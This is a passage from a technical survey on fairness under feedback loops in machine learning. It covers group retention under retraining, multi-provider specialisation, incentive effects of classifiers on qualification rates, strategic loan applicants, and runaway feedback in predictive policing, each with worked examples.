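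However, a constraint helps only if it equalises whatever makes users leave. If people leave a loan service because it rejects them, equal acceptance rates will equalise departures but equal error rates won't. If A's users have a better alternative than B's, equal losses still lead to unequal retention. Zhang and colleagues suggest modelling arrivals and departures first, then searching for decisions that bring long-run headcounts closest to the ratio of arrivals. This requires data on why users come and go. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* likewise argues that the best definition of fairness depends on how users behave.

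Even the right constraint may not restore a disturbed mix. In the two-point example, 0 is the only prediction that gives both groups the same loss. In a closed population, both groups then grow or shrink at the same rate, so the mix stays as it is, whether that is 50% or 99% A. Robust training has the same effect as long as the resulting prediction is 0.

The mix does recover if newcomers are evenly split between the groups. Suppose $c = 1$, so that 37% of users stay each round. If a promotion raises A's share to 60% without changing the total number of users, the share falls to 53.7% after one round and 51.4% after two. The newcomers cause this recovery, and the constraint only keeps retraining from counteracting it. If 70% of newcomers belonged to A, A's share would move to 70%, and if newcomers had the same mix as existing users, it would not change.

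### What it costs to keep both groups

The two-point example shows what each rule does when A has 60% of a closed population:

| Rule | What the developer must know | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | nothing about groups | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 | rises |
| Mirrored mix | group labels and $p^*$ | 1.44 | 0.64 | 1.12 | falls to 50% |
| Robust training | a lower bound on the smallest share | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays at 60% |
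| Equal loss | group labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays at 60% |

At the even mix, all four rules predict 0 and have an average loss of 1, so choosing a stable rule does not raise the loss there. But the developer gives up an improvement, since exclusion would bring the average loss down to 0.

Keeping the mix even may also leave the platform with fewer users. In the version with newcomers at $c = 1$ in which 5% of users leave each round whatever their loss, and $n$ users from each group arrive, an even mix supports about $3.1n$ users in total. After A takes over, the total is about $16n$. B's headcount is then a third lower than at the even mix, but A's is about ten times as high, so an operator who cares only about the number of users would let A take over.

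Whether that is better for users depends on what happens to the people who leave, since the average loss of 0 covers only those who remain. Suppose the population was half A and half B, and everyone in B now uses an alternative with loss $x$. The average over the original population is $x/2$, so keeping both groups is better if $x$ is above 2. If B users have to use the model trained for A, $x$ is 4 and coexistence is clearly better. If they have a good alternative, with $x$ below 2, excluding them gives a lower average loss than keeping both groups.

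A developer who prioritizes the worst-off group would keep both groups whenever $x$ is above 1. Hashimoto and colleagues base their rule on this principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. They also cite objections that the principle is extremely risk-averse and protects an abstract worst-off group instead of actual people or demographic groups. They consider robust training unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the users it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

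Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured a similar trade-off on synthetic data, with 80% of examples from one group and 20% from the other. Individuals changed their features in response to the classifier, but the group shares were fixed. After 30 rounds of retraining, the classifier trained on average loss was 89.3% accurate on the majority and 54.0% on the minority. With robust training, these figures were 68.7% and 67.0%. Minority accuracy was therefore 13 points higher, but overall accuracy fell from 83.4% to 68.4%. If accuracy drove group growth, the minority's share would still shrink under robust training, but about twenty times more slowly.

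Saig and Rosenfeld hold that whether coexistence is desirable depends on the setting. A recommendation platform may want a varied audience and varied content, while users of video formats or payment systems may benefit from settling on one standard. With an oracle learner, holding the population at a mixed equilibrium means accepting lower accuracy than some other mix would give, unless accuracy is the same at every mix. Where coexistence is mutualistic, as it can be with imperfect learners, stabilising the mix benefits everyone.

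Keeping a group can also bring benefits later. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) studies virtual power plants, which pay many small electricity users to adjust their demand. It argues that sharing the work more fairly can keep users participating and so enlarge the pool the operator profits from. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, find that once borrowers' credit scores have changed in response to lending decisions, a fairer policy can give the lender a lower loss than one that looked better on the original data. But they warn that when the loss is based on accuracy, this gain may come from applicants becoming less qualified.

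Keeping as many participants as possible isn't necessarily the best aim. Kiyohara and colleagues simulated a platform with 20 groups of viewers and 20 groups of content providers. Random recommendations kept the most providers, but a policy that accounted for future participation produced higher total welfare. To compute that policy, they assumed the platform knew exactly how participation responds to its recommendations.

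Much of the loss in the two-point example arises because the model must give everyone the same prediction. If it could tell the groups apart, it could predict $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, and both groups would have a loss of 0 at any mix. Shashidhar and colleagues' recommender can keep both groups for this reason, without a special training rule. A developer who has the group labels needed for mirroring or equal loss could therefore first try using them as a model input, or training a separate model for each group.

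## Models in which users choose among several classifiers

In the models so far, users who get bad results leave, and the data no longer includes them. But a B speaker who gives up on one speech recogniser can switch to another. The company that makes the second recogniser also retrains it on its own users, so the B speakers who switch improve it.

Dean, Curmei and colleagues analyse this situation in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022). Group $i$ makes up a fixed share $\beta_i$ of all users, and a fraction $\alpha_{ij}$ of the group uses provider $j$. Provider $j$'s model has parameters $\theta_j$ and gives the group an average loss of $R_i(\theta_j)$. Nobody joins or leaves the market, so only the fractions $\alpha_{ij}$ and the models change. The average loss over all users, which Dean and colleagues call the total risk, is

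$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i \sum_j \beta_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,R_i(\theta_j).$$

Their results need only two conditions on behaviour, and neither requires users or providers to anticipate how the other will react. The first is that, if the models were fixed, each group would keep shifting towards providers that give it a lower loss until it reached the best one. The second is that each provider would keep lowering the average loss of its current users, if those users stayed put, until that loss could go no lower. Full retraining and gradient descent with suitable step sizes both meet the second condition.

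### Two groups and two providers

In the earlier two-point example, A users are at $+1$, B users are at $-1$, and the groups are equally large. Each provider predicts the mean of its own users. Each round, the fraction of a group at each provider is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{-\gamma \times \text{loss}}$, where $\gamma$ sets how strongly users react. This *multiplicative weights* rule is Dean and colleagues' main example of user behavior.

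If both providers have an even mix, both predict 0 and nobody has a reason to switch. Now suppose that provider 1 happens to have 51% of the A users and 49% of the B users. It predicts 0.02, and provider 2 predicts −0.02. An A user's loss is 0.96 at provider 1 and 1.04 at provider 2, so some A users move to provider 1. For B users the losses are the other way round. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the imbalance roughly doubles each round at first:

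| Round | A users at provider 1 | B users at provider 1 | Provider 1 predicts | Average loss, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 49% | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 54% | 46% | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 65% | 35% | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 78% | 22% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 91% | 9% | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A small imbalance grows by a factor of $1 + 2\gamma$ per round, the same factor as in a closed population with one provider. The average loss falls to zero in both cases, but with one provider this happened because the average no longer counted the B users, whereas here all users, including those in B, remain in the market.

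The two user bases have to differ in composition, not only in size. If provider 1 had 60% of both groups, both providers would still predict 0, and provider 1 would stay larger. B doesn't have to be as large as A. If A makes up 70% of all users, the multiplier at $\gamma = 0.5$ drops from 2 to 1.84, but B still ends up with a provider of its own.

### Why the groups separate

Total risk falls when users switch to a better provider and when a provider retrains. Dean and colleagues conclude that total risk never rises, although the loss of a single group or provider can. They also state that total risk strictly decreases unless it is at a local minimum. The exactly even split is an exception, because users and providers stay as they are there, even though any small imbalance would lead to a lower total.

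We can find where the process can end by assuming that every provider has trained the best model for its current users. For any fixed set of models, the total risk is linear in the fractions $\alpha_{ij}$. The lowest achievable total is a minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, meaning it never bends upwards. Apart from flat stretches, its minima are at the corners of its domain, where every $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0 or 1 and each group therefore uses a single provider. Dean and colleagues call this a *segmented* allocation.

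The same geometry leaves only one group when there is a single oracle learner, in which case the corners are populations with only one group. Here the group sizes are fixed, and the corners are ways of assigning groups to providers.

Once each provider has trained the best model for its users, a segmented allocation is stable if every group strictly prefers its current provider, and unstable if some group would prefer to switch. A group can also stay spread over several providers, but if the losses are strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), this can be stable only if each of those providers offers the model that is best for that group. Arbitrarily small changes to the losses would destroy all such equilibria. Strong convexity also rules out the neutral ranges that a compromise boundary can create, because the best model then changes whenever the mix of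 groups changes.

The argument fails if providers minimise one loss while users respond to another. One example is the support vector machine whose bias towards the more common label kept a mix of two groups stable. If one of two such providers gets slightly more A users, its threshold moves in the direction that harms A more than B. The other provider's threshold moves the opposite way, so A users switch to it and the even mix returns at both. Users may also want something other than accuracy. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies users who seek whichever service will give them a positive decision. Retraining on current data alone can then oscillate, whereas retraining that also uses past observations converges for certain loss functions.

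Users also make mistakes, so Su and Dean's *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (2024) lets a fraction $\zeta$ of them pick a provider at random. Users arrive one at a time, and only the chosen provider updates its model. Su and Dean prove that the models still converge to stationary points of the average loss. In the two-point example with $\zeta = 0.2$, the random choosers keep the groups from separating completely. Provider 1 ends up with 90% A users and 10% B users and predicts 0.8.

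Separation can fail altogether if users' choices each round don't build on their earlier ones. Suppose users pick a provider with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{loss}/t}$, where a higher *temperature* $t$ makes choices more random. At $t = 1$, about 98% of A users end up at one provider. Above $t = 2$, the even mix is stable and both providers keep serving everyone equally badly.

### More groups than providers

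When there are more groups than providers, some groups have to share a provider, and which groups share depends on the starting point. Dean and colleagues point out that finding the best assignment of groups to models is a version of $k$-means clustering, with groups as the data points and models as the cluster centres. Finding the best clusters is computationally hard in general, so there is little reason to expect uncoordinated retraining to do it.

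They give an example with three groups and two providers. With numbers filled in, groups A and B each have 45% of users and lie at 0 and 1, and group C has 10% and lies at 6. The best arrangement puts A and B together and gives C its own provider, for an average loss of 0.225. If B and C start out sharing a provider instead, that provider predicts 1.91. B then has a loss of 0.83 and would have a loss of 1 at A's provider. C has a loss of 16.7 and would have 36 at A's provider, so neither provider serves it well, though it remains in the market. Neither group would gain by switching, so this arrangement is also stable, with an average loss about nine times as high.

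Dean and colleagues show that adding a provider can lower total risk. If a provider splits into two identical halves, a small disturbance leads to strictly lower total risk, unless every group using that provider already had its ideal model. In a simulation with 50 groups, they kept splitting providers this way until there were as many providers as groups. Total risk fell, but some groups were worse off after a new provider joined because the groups they shared a model with had changed.

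They also ran a simulation with losses from real data, where the task was to predict commuting times for six racial groups in the 2018 California census. The groups ranged from 1.2% to 61% of the population, and each started almost evenly spread over three providers. The allocation again became segmented. Because the users' switching was simulated, this shows that real differences between groups can be large enough to drive the separation, but it isn't evidence of how commuters choose an app.

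Since the starting models matter so much, a company that runs several services can try to choose them well. *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users* (Bose, 2023) proposes collecting data from a small, adaptively chosen set of users before launch. The resulting total loss is at most the best possible loss times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of services.

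### Whether segmentation is exclusion

Segmentation excludes B users from provider 1's training data, which contain only A users. Across the market, though, both groups keep their shares and each gets a better model than before. Whether the exclusion or the market-wide result matters more to a B speaker depends on what the alternative is.

Suppose there is only one provider, and the alternative is to type instead of speaking. Dean and colleagues allow for this with a "null learner" that never changes. In the two-point example, let typing be as bad as a loss of $x$ for both groups:

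| Loss from typing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| $x < 1$ | one group uses the recogniser, the other types |
| $1 < x < 4$ | both use it, or one uses it and the other types |
| $x > 4$ | both use it |

In the middle range, whether B users use the model depends on history. If they are already using it, their loss is 1 and they stay. If they have left, their loss would be 4, so they don't return. Because the size of each group is fixed, a better-served A group doesn't push B out by growing faster, as it can in the replicator equation. B users leave only if typing is better for them.

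A second provider that learns from B users removes this trap, provided it can get enough data. The theory of Dean and colleagues assumes that each provider knows the exact losses of its users, so a provider with ten users trains as good a model as one with ten million. To see what changes with limited data, suppose that values within each group vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the group means are a distance $d$ apart. An established provider trained on A costs a B user $d^2$ in extra loss. A new provider that averages $n$ examples from B users costs them $\sigma^2/n$. The new provider is therefore better once

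$$n > (\sigma/d)^2 .$$

If the groups differ by a tenth of the variation within each group, 100 examples are enough, but if they differ by a hundredth, 10,000 are needed. A new provider therefore has the most difficulty entering the market for a group that the established provider serves only slightly badly, although such a group also has the least to gain.

In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020) simulated several predictors competing for users, each of whom gave one example to one predictor. When users could usually tell which predictor was right, the predictors specialised. On census income data, for instance, one specialised in men and another in women. But the total number of users was fixed, so more predictors meant less data for each. With nearest-neighbour classifiers on a dataset of hand postures, the accuracy of the predictions users received peaked at 16 predictors.

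Segmentation also leaves users with a poor fallback. In the two-point example, a B user who tries provider 1 has a loss of 1 before the groups separate and 4 afterwards. If provider 2 closes, its users have to rely on a model that is no longer trained on their group. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) calls this the overspecialisation trap. In its model, users follow a fixed habit with probability $\tau$ and otherwise choose the best provider. For any $\tau$ of at least one half, the paper constructs markets in which a provider's loss on the whole population becomes arbitrarily high, even though a single model could serve everyone well.

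Their remedy is for a provider to query its rivals' models on inputs from the whole population and add the answers to its training data. They tested it on employment data from the 2018 Alabama census, with five providers and simulated preferences. One provider's accuracy on the whole population rose from about 60% to 78%, within about a percentage point of a model trained on everyone. Around 50 queries produced most of the gain. This version requires the provider to know roughly which rival each kind of user prefers, though it still helped when some queries went to the wrong rival. The rivals must also allow such queries.

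### Providers that compete for market share

The providers above only try to please the users they already have. A provider that tries to gain market share also considers users it doesn't have, and this can be worse for a minority. In *Heterogeneous Data Game* (2025), Xu, Wang and Li study providers that choose models to attract as many users as possible. Users take the model with the lowest loss and split evenly between tied models. If there are two providers and one group has more than half of the users, then in the only equilibrium, both providers build the ideal model for that group.

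Suppose A has 60% of users. With both providers at $+1$, each gets half the market. A provider that switched to serving B would get only 40%, so both stay at $+1$ and B's users have a loss of 4 whichever provider they choose. With three providers, one does better by serving B, because 40% is more than a third of the market. By the same reasoning, a group with 10% of users gets its own provider only when there are more than ten providers. If no group has a majority, two providers have no equilibrium and keep changing their models in response to each other. When users choose randomly enough, the only equilibrium for two providers is for both to train on average loss over the whole population.

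Extra models don't necessarily help either. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) consider platforms that pick from a shared pool of finished models instead of training their own. In one example, two platforms choose different models, and two equally common types of user get an average quality of 0.85. When a third model enters the pool, both platforms adopt it, and average quality falls to 0.84.

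These results describe states in which providers have no reason to change course, but not whether providers reach them. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, propose a way to train classifiers for market share and find that their simulated markets converge quickly. They also find that the timing of market entry and model updates can be crucial.

### When the suppliers of content respond too

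On a video platform, a viewer group's alternative may be a different kind of content on the same platform. It will be good only if enough people make it, and they will make it only if someone watches. Kiyohara and colleagues model both responses. If the platform shows viewer group $k$ content from creator group $l$ with probability $\pi_{kl}$, the viewers' satisfaction and the creators' exposure are

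$$s_k = \sum_l \pi_{kl}\bigl(b_{kl} + f_{kl}(\lambda_l)\bigr), \qquad e_l = \sum_k \pi_{kl}\,\lambda_k .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of a group, $b_{kl}$ measures how well the content suits the viewers, and $f_{kl}$ is the extra quality from having more creators to choose from. Satisfied viewers and well-exposed creators grow in number.

Suppose a viewer group rates sports videos at 5 no matter how many people make them. It rates science videos at 4 now, but would rate them at 7 if there were many more creators. A platform that always shows the best current match recommends sports, so science creators get no exposure from this group and the better option never develops. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal when the responses are linear and quality grows equally for all creator groups, but it can fail when growth differs, as in this example.

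They suggest that spreading exposure evenly rules out polarised equilibria, because these violate their condition for stability. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so an equilibrium that violates it might still be stable. The simulations are also inconclusive. Random recommendations beat the best current match in the simulation with synthetic data, but the best current match did better when preferences were estimated from KuaiRec, a dataset of 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos. The best policy on KuaiRec gave 60% weight to recommendations chosen for their effect on future participation and 40% to the best current match.

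## Models in which decisions change who qualifies or who is recorded

The decisions of an employer or a bank can change the correct labels, whereas a person misheard by a speech recogniser may leave, but the correct transcript of what they said stays the same. If employers rarely hire from a group, fewer of its members may find it worthwhile to train for the job, and the next round of data contains fewer qualified applicants from that group. The group's size stays fixed, but its *qualification rate*, the share of its members who are qualified, falls.

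### How a belief about a group confirms itself

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model employers who decide which workers get a demanding, better-rewarded job. Employers see each worker's group, B or W, and a noisy test result. Before the test, workers decide whether to become qualified. The cost of doing so varies between workers, but its distribution is the same in both groups.

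In one of their examples, only qualified workers can pass the test and only unqualified workers can fail it, but some results are unclear. Suppose 30% of qualified workers and 20% of unqualified workers get an unclear result. The job is worth 0.7 to a worker, workers' costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an unqualified worker in the job costs the employer 1.5 times what a qualified one brings in. Employers then give the job to workers with unclear results only if they believe at least half of the workers' group is qualified.

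| Employers' belief about the group | Unclear results | Qualified workers who get the job | Unqualified workers who get the job | Workers who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half are qualified | accepted | 100% | 20% | 56% |
| Fewer than half are qualified | rejected | 70% | 0% | 49% |

In the first row, qualifying raises a worker's chance of getting the job by 80 percentage points. That is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the 56% of workers with costs below this amount qualify. In the second row, qualifying is worth only 0.49. Either belief is therefore correct once workers respond to it, and both equilibria are stable. Employers who are optimistic about W and pessimistic about B will find fewer qualified workers in B, even though the groups began with identical abilities. No single employer can change this, because workers don't know which employer they will meet.

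Employers set a separate standard for each group, so the groups don't compete as they do when they share a classifier. B workers would be in the same trap if there were no W workers. A common standard would give both groups the same incentive and so the same qualification rate. Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything that employers see. The remedy also depends on the groups being identical. *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions* shows that stereotypes caused by social inequality can persist when admissions ignore group membership.

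### One classifier for two different groups

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extend this model to groups whose qualified members look different in the data. People qualify if their cost is below

$$w\,(\mathrm{TPR}_k - \mathrm{FPR}_k),$$

where $w$ is the reward for being accepted, $\mathrm{TPR}_k$ is the share of qualified members of group $k$ whom the classifier accepts (the true positive rate), and $\mathrm{FPR}_k$ is the share of unqualified members whom it accepts (the false positive rate). The institution gains $p$ from each qualified person it accepts and loses $c$ from each unqualified one. Each round, it chooses the classifier that would earn the most at the current qualification rates.

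In one example, each person has a score between 0 and 1. In group 1, qualified members score above 0.4 and unqualified members score below it. In group 2, the dividing line is 0.8. The reward is 0.6, costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the institution accepts everyone above a single threshold.

| Threshold | Group 1's qualification rate | Group 2's qualification rate | Equilibrium |
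|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | stable |
| 0.57 | 43% | 43% | unstable |
| 0.8 | 20% | 60% | stable |

A threshold of 0.4 perfectly separates group 1's qualified members from its unqualified ones. It also accepts half of group 2's unqualified members, which halves that group's incentive to qualify. Everyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.8 is either a qualified member of group 1 or an unqualified member of group 2. The institution has no reason to move the threshold, because at these qualification rates it gains 1 from accepting these members of group 1 for every 0.875 it loses on those of group 2. (The example sets the group sizes and payoffs so that $p$ times the size of group 1 equals $c$ times the size of group 2.) At a threshold of 0.8, few members of group 1 qualify, so accepting scores between 0.4 and 0.8 would gain only 0.33 for every 0.5 lost. At 0.57, gains and losses are equal,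 and the slightest change in either group moves the threshold to 0.4 or 0.8.

This pattern requires a reward between about 0.55 and 0.69. The only equilibrium is the threshold of 0.8 when the reward is lower and the threshold of 0.4 when it is higher.

A second example produces either two stable equilibria or a cycle, depending on the institution's payoffs. The groups are equally large, and each has its own best straight boundary through the same cloud of points. If the boundaries are 45 degrees apart, each misclassifies a quarter of the qualified members and a quarter of the unqualified members of the other group. With the same reward and costs as before, 60% of members are qualified in the group whose boundary the institution uses, and 30% are in the other group.

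To decide which boundary to use, the institution compares the cost of errors in the two groups. If a group's qualification rate is $\pi$, misclassifying a given fraction of its members costs an amount proportional to

$$p\,\pi + c\,(1-\pi) = c + (p-c)\,\pi .$$

When $p$ is larger than $c$, errors cause a larger loss in the group with the higher qualification rate. The institution uses that group's boundary, which keeps its rate high, so both one-sided outcomes are stable. When $p$ is smaller than $c$, errors cause a larger loss in the group with the lower rate. The institution switches to that group's boundary, and that group's rate rises to 60% while the other group's falls to 30%. The institution then switches back in the next round, so the groups swap places indefinitely.

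The size of this cycle depends on how fast people respond. In Liu and colleagues' model, everyone decides again each round. If only a tenth of each group did so, the gap between the groups would alternate between plus and minus 1.6 percentage points instead of plus and minus 30, and both qualification rates would stay close to 45%. Favouring the less qualified group pushes the rates together, but it overshoots when people respond quickly, just as training on a mirrored mix overshoots when the developer retrains too rarely.

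A separate classifier for each group would raise both rates to 60% in these examples. But if some qualified and unqualified members of the same group look alike, the trap that Coate and Loury describe can reappear within each group. Liu and colleagues simulated this with score distributions from a dataset of 301,536 US credit scores. With evenly spread costs, separate classifiers slightly raised the qualification rates of the White and Asian groups and slightly lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups, all by less than three percentage points. With other cost distributions, a group could have a far lower rate than under the shared classifier.

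### Gaps that persist through imitation

People may also copy successful members of their own group instead of calculating whether to qualify. Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, apply the replicator equation to the qualification rate of each group under a shared classifier. The groups differ only in their starting rates. If $U$ is the current advantage of being qualified, which is then the same in every group, the equation for group $k$'s rate is

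$$\dot\pi_k = \pi_k(1-\pi_k)\,U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k} = U .$$

The odds of being qualified grow by the same factor in every group, so the ratio of the odds between any two groups never changes. If two groups start at 30% and 60%, the second is at 78% when the first reaches 50%. If the advantage of being qualified then disappears, both rates stop changing. This equilibrium is neutral with respect to the gap, since the classifier neither widens nor closes it.

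Imitation preserves the gap because a group with few qualified members has few successful people to copy. In *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024), by contrast, a person's next qualification depends only on their current qualification and the decision they receive. Both groups then end up with the same distribution of qualifications, even without a penalty for discrimination.

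### When equal acceptance rates help

*Demographic parity*, another name for statistical parity, requires the institution to accept the same share of each group. Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, give a model in which this rule closes the gap completely. They assume that acceptance itself improves a group's prospects, for example because loans bring money into a community. Each round, the institution accepts the $n$ people with the highest scores, and these are exactly the people who will succeed, so its classifier is perfectly accurate. The mean score $\mu_k$ of group $k$ then changes according to

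$$\mu_k^{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_k^t + \beta \times (\text{share of group } k \text{ accepted}).$$

Their example has a protected group of 100 people, another group of 200, and 50 acceptances per round, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$. A mean of 5/3 in both groups is an unstable equilibrium. The acceptance threshold is high, so a slightly higher mean puts many more people above it. If the protected group starts with a slightly lower mean, its mean falls to zero and the other group receives all 50 acceptances.

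With exponentially distributed scores, each round multiplies a small gap by $1 - \alpha + \alpha\ln(1/P)$, where $P$ is the overall acceptance rate. Here $P$ is 1/6 and the gap grows by about 40% a round. The balanced state is unstable whenever the institution accepts fewer than about 37% of people. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) also finds that strategic behaviour amplifies under-representation in highly selective settings.

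Under demographic parity, both groups gain the same amount each round, so the gap between their means is multiplied by $1-\alpha$, which is one half here. The only remaining equilibrium has both means at 5/3. At first the institution has to reject some people who would have succeeded, but once the means are equal, the rule does not reduce accuracy.

In Coate and Loury's model, the same rule can make a group less qualified. In the example with the three test results, employers initially give the demanding job to 65% of W workers and 34% of B workers. If B workers make up 5% of the workforce and a regulator requires equal rates, the cheapest way to comply is to leave the standard for the large W group alone and lower the one for B. Employers then accept every B worker with an unclear result and some who fail.

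B workers then have less reason to qualify, because they may get the job anyway. Their qualification rate falls from 49% to 44%, while the W workers' rate stays at 56%. At this equilibrium, which Coate and Loury call patronising, both groups get the job 65% of the time, but only because employers accept 21% of the B workers who fail the test. There is also an equilibrium in which B workers qualify at 56%, but it is unstable, since a small shortfall grows by 27% a round.

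The two models give different results because Paaßen and colleagues assume that being accepted makes people more qualified, whereas Coate and Loury's workers respond to how much qualifying improves their chances of being accepted. Equal acceptance rates can raise a group's acceptances while reducing that improvement. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) likewise finds that fairness constraints sometimes reinforce an existing disparity, and that even where they could work, the result is sensitive to the problem's parameters.

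As a rough rule, Coate and Loury say that equal-rate requirements eliminate stereotypes if the test reveals little about qualifications, or if qualifying is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. Otherwise they generally prefer a bonus for B workers who get the demanding job. In the example, a bonus of 0.02 raises B's qualification rate under the strict standard to 50.4%. Employers then start accepting unclear results, the rate rises further, and the bonus is no longer needed. If employers give the job to no B workers, the bonus can't work because nobody expects to receive it, and an equal-rate requirement may be the only way to make progress.

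In *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024), minority members who succeed after being admitted act as role models for later applicants. A policy that pursues fairness only in the current round can shrink the minority's share of applicants over time, although institutions can avoid this by helping more of the people they admit succeed. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that fairness constraints reduce improvement in the disadvantaged group when a firm ignores how applicants will respond, but that a firm that anticipates their responses can use the same constraints to keep encouraging improvement.

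### Applicants who fake their qualifications

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models banks and loan applicants who all adapt to one another. Good applicants, who would repay a loan, can apply as they are or pay 5 to strengthen their application. Bad applicants can pay 5 to become able to repay, or pay 1 to pretend they can. A loan is worth 50 to any applicant. Banks choose between a medium and a high standard. They gain 10 from a loan to someone who can repay and lose 50 on any other loan. Strategies spread according to the replicator equation.

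In the baseline version, the medium standard accepts fakers, and the high standard accepts only good applicants who have strengthened their application. Faking costs less than improving and is never less successful, so all bad applicants end up faking. There are two possible stable states:

- All banks use the high standard, and good applicants pay extra to meet it. This state is always stable.
- All banks use the medium standard and accept good applicants and fakers alike. This state is stable only if more than 83% of applicants are good, because otherwise the banks lose more on fakers than they gain on everyone else.

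When 85% of applicants are good, only 15% of starting points lead to the medium standard.

If medium-standard banks could detect every faker, bad applicants would have to improve to get a loan. When half of the applicants are good, 96% of starting points then lead to a state in which all banks use the medium standard, good applicants face no extra burden and bad applicants improve. Couto and colleagues acknowledge that perfect detection is a strong assumption, so they also study *recourse*, in which medium-standard banks still can't detect fakers, but high-standard banks tell rejected applicants how to qualify and accept those who really improve.

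With half of the applicants good and all strategies equally common at the start, recourse leads every bad applicant to improve. But about 65% of banks keep the high standard, so good applicants still pay extra. If many banks start with the medium standard and many applicants start by improving, the mix of strategies cycles instead. Medium-standard banks make faking worthwhile, fakers make the high standard more profitable, and high-standard banks make improvement worthwhile again. The cycle is centred on a state where 92% of banks use the medium standard and 20% of bad applicants fake. Good and bad applicants are both better off there than in the baseline outcome, where all banks use the high standard, but banks earn an average of 4 per applicant instead of 5.

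Faster retraining can harm the banks. In a baseline where they gain 20 from each good loan and 85% of applicants are good, 30% of starting points lead to the state in which banks accept fakers. If banks adapt five times as fast, the share rises to 52%, because they relax their standards before good applicants start to exceed them.

### Police patrols and the records they produce

A decision can also change the data without changing the people. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) considers a police department that sends an officer to one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to past crime records. The officer can record crime only in the area they visit, so an area with more records gets more visits and more chances to add to its records.

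They represent this as an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, the department adds another ball of that colour. If the urn contains $N$ balls and a share $x$ of them are red, the expected daily change in $x$ is approximately

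$$\frac{(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\,x(1-x)}{N} .$$

This is the two-group replicator equation with the discovery rates as fitness, except that the steps become smaller as records accumulate. If crime rates are equal, every mix is neutral, and the share of visits settles at a random value that depends on the early draws, so the department never learns that the areas are the same. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

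Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually goes only to B. As with a classifier trained once, a constant advantage of any size leads to exclusion. But this can take an extremely long time, since B's records would have to grow by a factor of about 30 billion to go from half of the total to 90%. B takes over much faster if the department discards old records, because the effect of each new record on the proportions then stops shrinking.

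Crimes reported by residents have the same effect as newcomers in a headcount model, since reports come from both areas wherever the officer goes. They keep either area from losing all patrols, but patrols still don't match each area's share of crime. In a comparison of two Oakland areas based on estimated drug use, one had 56.7% of the crime. The urn model gives that area about 60% of patrols when reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally. When only discovered crimes were counted, simulated patrols eventually all went to that area.

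The department can correct for its own choices. If it sends 90% of patrols to A, it should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The expected additions are then

$$x\lambda_A(1-x) \quad\text{for A,}\qquad (1-x)\lambda_B\,x \quad\text{for B,}$$

so new records arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ whatever the current mix. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its patrol rates appeared to fluctuate around the right share instead of varying widely between runs. For reported crimes, which don't depend on patrols, the correction is different.

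The correction works only if officers who visit an area find crime at its true rate. If two areas have equal crime but officers record 50% more of it in one, the corrected urn still sends 60% of patrols to that area. Employers have a similar problem, because they observe performance only among the people they hire. *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination* models two groups with the same skills. If a firm is initially too poor at evaluating one group, that group's hiring rate falls to zero.

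### What carries over from headcount models

The headcount results about stability carry over most directly. A small advantage grows if it leads to decisions that increase it, and a steady source of outside data can limit it. The proof that an oracle learner leaves only one group does not carry over, because it requires users to benefit from the same accuracy that the learner maximises. Couto and colleagues point out that Saig and Rosenfeld make this assumption, whereas an unqualified loan applicant benefits from the bank's mistakes.

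The conflict also appears in the model of Liu and colleagues. The institution's best achievable profit is a convex function of the qualification rates, just as an oracle learner's accuracy is a convex function of the mix. Its slope with respect to group $k$'s rate is proportional to

$$p\,\mathrm{TPR}_k + c\,\mathrm{FPR}_k ,$$

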